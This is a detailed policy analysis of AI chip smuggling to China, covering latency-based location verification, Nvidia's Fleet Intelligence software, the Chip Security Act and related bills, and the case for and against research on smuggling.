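A very cautious regulator would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because radio and laser links can be faster than fibre. With that speed, the Osaka circle would grow to about 1,400 km and the honest chip in Tokyo would fail the test. Based on some experiments with real reply times, Brass and Aarne thought this stricter limit might fail honest chips more than half the time. Adding landmarks would reduce these failures but cost more.

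### Why the key must stay secret

Someone with a smuggled chip in Shenzhen can easily delay its replies, but that only makes the chip look farther from the landmark. To pass as a chip in Singapore, it would have to answer a landmark there sooner than a signal could make the round trip to Shenzhen. Relaying the replies through a computer in Singapore doesn't help, because that computer can't sign the challenge and has to wait for the chip to do it.

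This protection applies to proving that a chip is not in China. Finding a chip's unknown location is harder, because it requires comparing delays from several landmarks, and extra delay on some of the routes can shift the result. Brass and Aarne thought this harder problem needed more research, but that manufacturers should probably add the simpler check as soon as possible.

The protection fails if someone copies the key, because a computer near the landmark could then answer for a chip anywhere in the world. The key therefore has to be stored in a part of the chip that the owner can't read, even in a laboratory. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access may be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead, and their prototype correctly identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

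It is not clear whether fingerprinting would work for millions of chips. If the method misidentified 0.1% of them, a register of ten million would contain 10,000 errors. Someone might also be able to imitate a chip's fingerprint, even if the method scores well at telling chips apart.

The landmarks have to be secure too, since a hacked landmark could report false times. They are safer outside China, where Chinese government agents would have less physical access to them. Landmarks there are enough for the anti-smuggling check, which only needs them near the places where chips are allowed to be.

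### When a chip does not answer

A smuggler's simplest response is to keep the chip off the network that the landmarks use. An unanswered challenge is weak evidence that a particular chip was smuggled, because the chip may be broken, switched off or still in its box. Some honest owners also keep their chips offline for security. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that campaigns for mandatory location verification, suggests on-site audits as an alternative for these owners.

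The evidence is much stronger when many chips stop responding together, because breakdowns could explain only a few of them. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 1,000 stopped responding in the same week, the owner would have to explain why, and an inspector could check the explanation.

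The check would help most in cases like the one The Information reported about DeepSeek, in which smugglers allegedly took the servers apart after an inspection. The chips would have responded at first, then stopped when someone unplugged them. Dummy servers would not have passed the check, because a non-working copy can't sign a challenge.

The method is weaker against chips that never reach their declared data centre. Avellar notes that chips can't respond while they are in transit or in a warehouse, so their location can't be checked between export and installation. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 allegedly had servers repacked for China soon after they arrived. If the supplier had expected every server to respond within, say, three months of delivery, it would have noticed the first missing servers too late to get them back, but it could have refused later orders, because Company-1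 bought servers over two years.

Someone also has to know which chips should be responding and from where. Without a register like the one Grunewald and Fist's transfer reports would create, nobody would notice that a chip had never responded. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times.

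A company in China that bought smuggled chips has no reason to answer a location check and is largely beyond the reach of US law. A missed check instead puts pressure on the buyer that promised to keep the chips in Malaysia or Singapore, provided that buyer is more than a shell company.

### Satellites, trackers and inspectors

Satellite positioning is an alternative, and is accurate to a few metres in good conditions. But the receiver needs a clear signal, which is hard to get inside a data centre, and would take up scarce space on an AI chip. Ordinary satellite signals are also easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to do so for about $200. Internet addresses, Wi-Fi networks and mobile phone masts can also reveal a location, but are similarly easy to fake.

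Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in certain chip shipments at high risk of diversion. Trackers cover transport, which delay checks miss. But they follow a box or a server, not the chip itself, and someone has to choose the right shipments in advance.

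The precision figures in this table are IAPS's, except for the last two rows.

| Method | Precision | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3–100 m | With a clear satellite signal | Easy to fake, unreliable indoors |
| Internet address, Wi-Fi or phone masts | 50–500 m under good conditions | While connected | Easy to falsify |
| Reply delay | 10–1,000 km | While the chip is running and connected | Depends on a secret key and secure landmarks |
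| Tracker in a shipment | Varies by device | Mainly during transport | Follows the package |
| On-site inspection | Exact | On the day of the visit | Needs staff and access |

Avellar and CSET both recommend using delay checks to find suspicious cases and physical inspections to investigate them. This would suit BIS, which has few officers abroad and chooses its inspections haphazardly. In May 2025, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly presented the method as a way to direct scarce enforcement staff.

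### Prototypes, timelines and costs

Public tests so far show that the basic mechanism works. According to Avellar, developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks its own AI chips in its data centres. But Google controls both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations, so its tracking is weak evidence that the method would catch smugglers.

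The method probably needs no new hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, found evidence in Nvidia's documentation that its processors already contain the necessary key. If they do, an update to the chip's firmware (its low-level software) could be enough. That would avoid the two to three years that a major change to a chip's design typically takes.

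Estimates of how long it would take range from six months to four years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar lists it among the methods that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but estimates that it would take two to four years. The longer estimate may reflect a harder task, since a system for monitoring an international agreement has to withstand governments as well as smugglers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also says that network delays are not enough on their own and proposes combining them with other evidence.

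The expected cost has risen since the first proposal. In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that at most a few dozen landmarks would cover the world, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar now estimates under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The yearly figure matches an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

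Delay checks become cheaper per chip as the number of chips grows. With one million chips, the landmark network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, at least as much as the $2.50 that IAPS estimates for random audits by private inspectors. With ten million chips, the same network would cost $0.25 to $1.25 per chip, while audits would still cost about $2.50. These figures leave out the cost of investigating silent chips, which could be large if many of them turned out not to have been smuggled.

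### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It presented the product mainly as a way for data centre operators to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and performance. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses communication delays and other server data to assess whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

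The service depends on a small program that runs on each server and sends data to Nvidia's cloud. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The service also supports Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but without this confirmation. Since a prototype exists for the H100, Nvidia could probably offer a stronger check on Hopper.

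On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer, specialised companies that rent out AI computing power. They will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

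Nvidia is right to start with cloud companies. Megaspeed is one, and other alleged front companies said they would rent out their servers. But the announced requirement does not cover universities, ordinary companies or resellers, so a smuggler could try to buy through one of them instead.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement. Even if all 100,000 were Blackwells, each equivalent to 2.5 H100e, they would make up about 1% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Nvidia has not said publicly how many missing chips, if any, the software has found.

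Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it would be checking. CSET recommends that a third party approved by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. This wouldn't make the timing any harder for a smuggler to fake, but an outside operator would have less reason to overlook a good customer whose chips had stopped responding.

### Is it feasible?

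Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology and chip trade associations have also argued that location verification needs to be validated on a global scale before it is mandated. The Center for AI Safety objects that this is a catch-22, because companies can't test a global system that the industry refuses to deploy.

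Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsored the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could technically implement the bill's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

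This is one politician's recollection, and he supports the bill. Foster also said Nvidia never put anything in writing. But the Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop", which is close to what Foster remembers. Less than three weeks after his interview, Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for some customers, so it is now hard to argue that the basic technology is infeasible.

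The word "untested" is easier to defend, because a prototype and 100,000 chips with mostly cooperative owners do not show how the system would perform against a well-funded smuggler. CSET expects delay checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the checks' shortcomings have had too little attention. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill does not specify what happens if someone breaks the chip's secure hardware or falsifies its signals. CSET suggests a trial period in which companies test different methods, which would answer some of these objections without giving the industry a reason to wait indefinitely.

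A broader criticism, published in Tech Policy Press, is that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair point about remote access, since location checks would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. But the checks are meant to find chips that someone has physically moved to China, and for that it is enough to know that a chip is still in Singapore.

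### The dispute over backdoors

In 2025, China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about whether its products contained backdoors (hidden ways to bypass a device's security) that could give the United States access, The Decoder reported. Nvidia firmly denied that they did. Chinese regulators also worried that location verification could be used to monitor chips, according to Evertiq (2025), an electronics news site.

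Nvidia has used the same fear to argue against some American proposals. It said in 2025 that backdoors and remote off switches would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. When it announced its own software later that year, it said the product was not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

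A delay check does not need a backdoor. The check reveals that a certain chip is running and how quickly it replied, but gives the landmark no control over the chip and no access to the owner's data. Brass and Aarne describe the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about location. Software experts also told Reuters that location verification was possible without compromising security, according to The Decoder.

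Any new software that communicates with the outside world still carries risk, because it can contain mistakes that hackers exploit. Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a delay check needs, including data on power use and performance that could reveal how busy a customer's data centre is. A customer worried about privacy therefore has more reason to object to Nvidia's product than to the simpler check that Brass and Aarne proposed. CSIS warns that badly designed requirements could damage the trust that American chip sales depend on.

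Some proposals go further than checking location. Brass and Aarne mention "region locking", in which a chip stops working or loses some of its capabilities if its owner can't verify where it is. This would affect the final user in China, who could otherwise keep training models on a smuggled chip that never responds to a location check. But the chip would then contain something close to the remote off switch that Nvidia opposes and Chinese regulators fear, and a fault could shut down honest customers' data centres.

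## What would the bills before Congress require?

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory by ordering the Commerce Department to require some way of showing that exported AI chips have not gone to China. The department would choose the method, and the bill stops well short of requiring region locking. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put it and two other export control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US military policy. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other bills often try to attach them to it.

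As of 4 December, the leaders had not published the final text. The earlier drafts show what it will probably contain and how much less strict it has become since 2025.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced a companion bill in the House, according to FDD Action (2026), a national security campaign group that endorses it.

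Cotton's text gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on AI chips, and on servers containing them, before anyone exported them or passed them on abroad. It left the method open, requiring only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. This wording would help Commerce more today than in 2025, because Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use its location software.

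Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with, but a seller that never looked would have had nothing to report. The duty also probably would not have covered sales that needed no licence, which at the time included many sales to Southeast Asia. A November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries has since closed part of that gap.

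Finally, Commerce would have had a year to study stronger measures. These included checking what a chip is computing and changing how an illegally acquired chip works, which could mean slowing it down or disabling it. If Commerce found any of these measures appropriate, it would have had to require them within two more years.

### What the House changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us). Rehman (2026) quotes its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

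| | Senate text, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip was diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce must require reports when a check fails to clear a chip | Commerce may require such reports |
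| Stronger measures | Study within one year, then compulsory if appropriate | Study within two years, then optional | Study within two years, then optional |
| Register of exported chips | Optional | Optional | Optional |

In the biggest change, location verification became one option among several. Commerce could instead accept periodic on-site audits or inventories, or another method it considers reliable. This helps owners who keep their chips offline for security. But depending on which method Commerce chose, the law could require a check that would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, or one much like the inspections those servers allegedly fooled.

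One advantage of audits is that inspectors can check chips that are still in their boxes and so cannot reply to a challenge sent through a network. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after reaching a data centre, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Commerce could require both kinds of check, because the June text explicitly allows combinations.

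The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" lets Commerce exempt chips or customers for which it thinks checks are unworkable, but it can also be read as requiring the department to do everything workable. The June wording is weaker because it ties the requirement to recommendations that Commerce itself would write, so the department could limit the requirement by recommending little. The recommendations would have to be technically feasible and cost-effective, and to protect American technology leadership.

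One of the committee's changes made the bill stricter. The 2025 text would have required a company to report only what it happened to learn. The March text would require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A seller would therefore have to account for a chip that stopped responding, and could no longer avoid the duty by not asking questions. The June version keeps this trigger but makes the reporting rule optional, which undoes much of the added strictness.

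### Exemptions and the waiver

Huizenga's June text adds a third way for owners to comply, besides audits and location checks. An American company, its foreign subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable could periodically certify that all its chips are accounted for. An American company would have to show that it continuously controls, operates and repairs the chips, which would rule out a server maker that has sold them. The text does not clearly apply the same condition to the other organisations, so a lot would depend on how Commerce decided which foreign companies to trust.

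The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. Someone who bought servers from an American reseller and sent them abroad under a false label could therefore avoid the checks, unless the chip maker built them into every chip it sold. Companies that only make chips designed by other firms, as TSMC does for Nvidia, would also be exempt.

Commerce could waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests. It would also have to find that its existing powers could not deal with the problems caused by competing foreign chips, and send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days before the waiver. These conditions are demanding, although a department that wanted a waiver could point to Huawei's growing output.

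The amendment also addresses Nvidia's complaint about remote off switches. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a form of region locking) or location technology that needs physical changes to a chip, but it does not ban them either, and Commerce would keep its other powers. The limit on physical changes matters little for timed challenges if, as Petrie found, Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key.

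Huizenga's June text is also stronger than Cotton's bill on who can be made to supply information. Both would let Commerce keep a register of exported chips with their locations and users. Cotton's would have let it demand that information only from licence holders, whereas Huizenga's covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. That would include the distributors and small resellers that Nvidia and the server makers seldom check.

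### Audits that need not be random

In a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Laiba Rehman criticises the bill for asking only for "periodic" audits. If the owner knows when the inspectors are coming, it can move anything incriminating before they arrive. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but the criticism is sound, because spot checks are reliable only if the owner can't prepare for them. Under this wording, Commerce could still order random, unannounced visits, but it would not have to.

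Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the 2025 text would have required location checks by June 2027, while the later versions would require some form of check by December 2027. At Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, smugglers would move about 240,000 H100e in the extra six months. Earlier checks would have stopped only part of that, because they would apply only to new shipments and smugglers would adapt.

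The longer deadline has some merit, since six months was the most optimistic estimate of how soon a location check could be ready. With only 180 days, Commerce might have settled for whatever Nvidia already offered. Under the June text, it would report to Congress after 210 days, propose rules after 270 and finish them within a year. That leaves about three months for public comments and revisions, which is already tight for an agency that has lost many of its staff.

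The wait for stronger measures is harder to defend. They could come as late as December 2030, a year later than under Cotton's bill, and Commerce would no longer have to require them even if it found them appropriate.

In July 2025, a marked-up draft from the U.S. House of Representatives extended the deadlines to one year and added on-site audits. Rehman assumes that the chip industry's trade association got the deadlines extended, but the association didn't publish its objections until March 2026, so any industry pressure behind those changes must have come before the draft. A month after the draft, Huizenga tried to attach the act to the previous year's defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025).

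### Rewards for whistleblowers

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report smuggling and other export violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation by their employers. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays the same share of the penalties it collects in large cases.

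The idea suits chip smuggling because large schemes need many helpers, any of whom could report the scheme to BIS. Singapore's fraud investigation, for example, started with an anonymous tip. If BIS could collect the maximum fine of about $1 billion in the Supermicro case, an informant would receive about $100 million to $300 million.

But the reward depends on finding a violator who can pay. Someone who exposed a Malaysian shell company with no assets might get nothing, so the bill would mainly attract tips about companies with money, such as American suppliers, where proof of a violation might bring a large reward. The export fines that BIS imposed in fiscal 2024 totaled about $11.5 million, which would have produced at most $3.5 million in rewards. BIS would also need people to follow up the tips, and its investigators already have more cases than they can handle.

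### Chip sales, remote access and chipmaking equipment

Most of the other bills concern legal ways for China to obtain computing power, so they affect smuggling only indirectly.

| Bill | Main requirement | Likely effect on smuggling | One of the three for the defence bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Checks on where exported chips are | Makes diversion easier to detect | Yes |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards for whistleblowers | Makes diversion easier to detect | No |
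| AI Overwatch Act | A ban on the best chips and congressional review of other sales | May increase demand for smuggled chips | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Controls on renting chips abroad | May increase demand for smuggled chips | No, but the AI Overwatch Act has similar provisions |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment | May increase demand over several years | Yes |

Republican Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already bars Blackwell sales to China, but the bill would stop the administration from lifting the ban on its own, as it did with the H200.

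The 30-day review would apply to chips such as the H200. Cutting off legal sales can help smugglers, as the H20 ban did in 2025, but the immediate effect would be small because Nvidia has already stopped shipping the H200 to China.

In November 2026 the Remote Access Security Act was one of at least four chip bills that lawmakers were promoting, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). It would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. In June, House members John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill. It would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers were using US data centres to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI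 chips* (2026). Neither bill would help authorities find smuggled chips, and both could make smuggled chips more attractive to companies that now rent.

The MATCH Act would restrict Chinese purchases of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get US permission. If the bill worked, Huawei would make fewer or worse chips, and Nvidia's chips would become more valuable to smugglers.

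### The arguments over chip tracking

Supporters of the Chip Security Act present it as a way to sell more chips abroad as well as to stop smuggling. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that BIS must now either restrict exports broadly, which pushes foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept that many will be diverted. If sellers could prove where their chips were, BIS could approve more sales at less risk. Senator Tom Cotton argued in 2025 that the security measures would let the US "continue to expand access to U.S. technology", according to his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*.

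The argument is reasonable, but the bill does not guarantee the benefit. Under both the Senate text and the June amendment, Commerce would only recommend looser rules for chips with security mechanisms. Exporters would have to accept the checks before knowing whether sales would become easier.

Some of the campaign's other claims are weaker. Both texts would also let Commerce verify chip locations itself and keep a register of users, although the CAIS Action Fund assures readers that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while the campaign puts its output at only 200,000 a year. Many of Huawei's chips will stay in China, but foreign buyers may have more alternatives to Nvidia than the campaign suggests.

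Companies that develop location technology would profit from a law requiring exporters to use it, so their assurances that it works are less persuasive than an independent test would be.

The chip industry's main public argument against the bill is that location tracking may not be feasible. The June text addresses much of this concern. It allows audits instead of location checks, rules out any requirement to redesign chips, and requires Commerce to consult companies and consider cost and cybersecurity.

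Nvidia's Huang has made the broader argument that keeping the company out of China would surrender the market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). That is an objection to sales bans such as the AI Overwatch Act, but a weak one to checking that a server sold to Malaysia is still there, unless the checks drive honest customers away.

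The lobbying has covered both kinds of measure. In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia got the Gain AI Act removed from the defence package. The bill would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight it. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Nvidia and its rival AMD were again asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Beijing also objects to the measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains.

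### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

The bills had strong support before the Nvidia scandal. The House committee voted unanimously in March, and WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Banks had got his bill into the Senate's defence bill. The scandal probably made it harder for Nvidia to get the measures removed. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was developing a consensus on limiting chip exports to China.

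On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Scott endorsed the bills shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang admitted that smuggling happens, so the admission cannot have persuaded him.

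The negotiators made only minor changes to the three bills, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Some doubt remains about the Chip Security Act, because even a small change, such as "must" or "may" in the reporting rule, would matter a great deal. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said while promoting the package that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". The House versions would not necessarily require tagging, since Commerce could choose audits instead.

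The administration's position is mixed. President Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells or the newer Vera Rubin chips, and under his AI Action Plan, officials are to explore location verification. But the White House helped Nvidia defeat the Gain AI Act, and Trump helped Huang return as chief executive. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump on export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September.

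The bills have just passed the stage at which administrations usually push for last-minute changes, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Trump could now stop them only by persuading Congress to reopen the package or by vetoing the whole defence bill. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. Talking Points Memo reported on 24 November that tighter chip controls might again have the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto.

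Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. If opponents delayed the package until then, they would probably face another attempt soon, because Warren supports all three bills and is in line to lead the Banking Committee. The whistleblower bill is not in the package, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it separately in the next few weeks.

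## How high should smuggling rank for compute governance researchers?

Researchers proposed chip registers and location checks before either appeared in the Chip Security Act. They study smuggling because compute governance depends on a government's ability to keep chips from certain buyers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons this should be possible: a few companies dominate the supply chain, officials can count chips, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and large data centres are easy to detect because they use a lot of electricity.

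A single server on a pallet is much harder to detect than a data centre. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades, but note that chips are harder to find at ports because they are not radioactive. They treat smuggling as one of several ways around export controls, along with renting chips and using weaker ones.

### From future risk to priority

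Two reports in October 2023 examined smuggling, mainly as a future risk. In one, Grunewald and Aird defined large-scale smuggling, "somewhat arbitrarily", as more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, then the A100 and H100. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about that many A100s. Grunewald and Aird expected 25,000 new chips a year to sustain at least one Chinese AI developer for about five years. The other report, the CNAS paper, set a stricter goal, ideally no more than tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year.

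The yardstick is out of date because chips are faster and developers use more of them. In computing speed, 25,000 A100s equal about 3,200 B200s, which would fit in 400 servers and slightly exceed DePue's estimate for the final training run of Kimi K3. But even 25,000 B200s would have only about 5% of Colossus 2's computing power. A supply of chips can therefore be more than enough to train one competitive model but far too small to match a leading American developer.

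Smuggling has almost certainly passed the old threshold of 25,000 chips anyway, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 starts at 110,000. Grunewald and Aird guessed that BIS had a 70% chance of suspecting large-scale smuggling within a year of it reaching that threshold, and they thought this suspicion should be enough for the government to devote substantial resources to the problem. Their guess about suspicion looks about right, because the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, probably the year smuggling passed the threshold. They were too optimistic about resources, since BIS's enforcement budget rose by only about $1 million the following fiscal year.

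In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist called smuggling a national security priority. They cited press reports, online listings, China's long history of smuggling American technology, and Chinese developers' dependence on foreign chips. They counted 22 notable models that were developed only in China and whose hardware was known. Just two of these were trained on Chinese chips.

Grunewald and Fist were writing for the US government. Its priorities are not necessarily priorities for researchers, who have to compare smuggling with other subjects on which their work might achieve more.

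### The case for priority

Controls meant to keep chips from certain buyers fail if those buyers get them anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls depend on officials detecting diversion through third countries, but do not give them the means to do so. Evidence since 2025 supports this, because smuggled chips probably make up between a sixth and a third of China's AI compute.

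Few researchers seem to work on the problem. Erich Grunewald co-wrote both 2023 reports, the 2025 CNAS estimate and Avellar's 2026 guide to verification, and Epoch AI's estimate reuses parts of the CNAS model. One more careful study could therefore change what others assume. An extra researcher could still add a lot by measuring how much smuggling there is, but would now add little by looking for culprits, because by December 2026 congressional committees and the Justice Department were pursuing the main cases with legal powers that researchers lack.

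Modest research may also have influenced policy. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird suggested looking into licences for chip exports to important transit countries. BIS's November 2026 rule requires such licences for five countries, all but Brazil among the ten they had named as likely routes. They also wanted about $50 million more for BIS, and Congress added $44 million for fiscal 2026. The chip register they proposed is an option in the Chip Security Act.

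These matches do not prove influence, because BIS had its own investigations in Southeast Asia. The 2025 CNAS estimate cannot have prompted the Chip Security Act or the whistleblower bill, since senators introduced both before it came out. But campaigners did use the estimate. In endorsing the Chip Security Act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives the median, "an estimated 140,000" chips diverted in 2024, without its very wide range. If such a rough estimate can play a part in the debate over a bill, a better one is worth having.

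Some researchers are also thinking about a future international agreement on AI. In one proposal, governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and verify each other's compliance. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that smuggled chips could make this unworkable, because they may lack the financial and supply chain records that inspectors would use to trace them. Even a small hidden share could matter, since one per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 H100e, about as many as the final training run of Kimi K3 needed.

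Avellar argues that export controls offer a chance to test verification methods before such an agreement exists. Nuclear inspection shows why practice would help. According to Avellar, inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because they relied heavily on routine checks of individual facilities. They later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

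Export checks, however, are designed to show that a chip is outside China, while an agreement would also have to cover chips inside China, including those made by Huawei. Barnett thinks newly made chips are much easier to track than ones already sold. Good records of new chips would therefore help an agreement more than a better estimate of how many old ones were smuggled.

### The case against

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute produces a better model, so developers with the most chips advance too.

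Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 25,000 chips today would need about 900 in three years at the slow rate, or about seven in two years at the fast rate.

Running a trained model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. No proposed chip register would cover consumer graphics cards.

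A rough calculation shows how little time a complete end to smuggling might buy. Suppose it would cut China's compute by a third, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled share. If efficiency triples every year, Chinese developers would make up the loss in:

ln(1 ÷ (1 − 1/3)) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.37 years

That is about four and a half months, or about five weeks with a 60-fold yearly gain. The calculation treats all compute as interchangeable, so it understates the effect on any developer that depends mostly on smuggled chips. It also assumes that efficiency would improve as fast with fewer chips, although developers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

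The delay matters more if the aim is to preserve an American lead. Better algorithms help American developers too, so China would stay further behind for as long as the smuggling was stopped. Sastry and colleagues likewise argue that the strength of the efficiency objection depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter.

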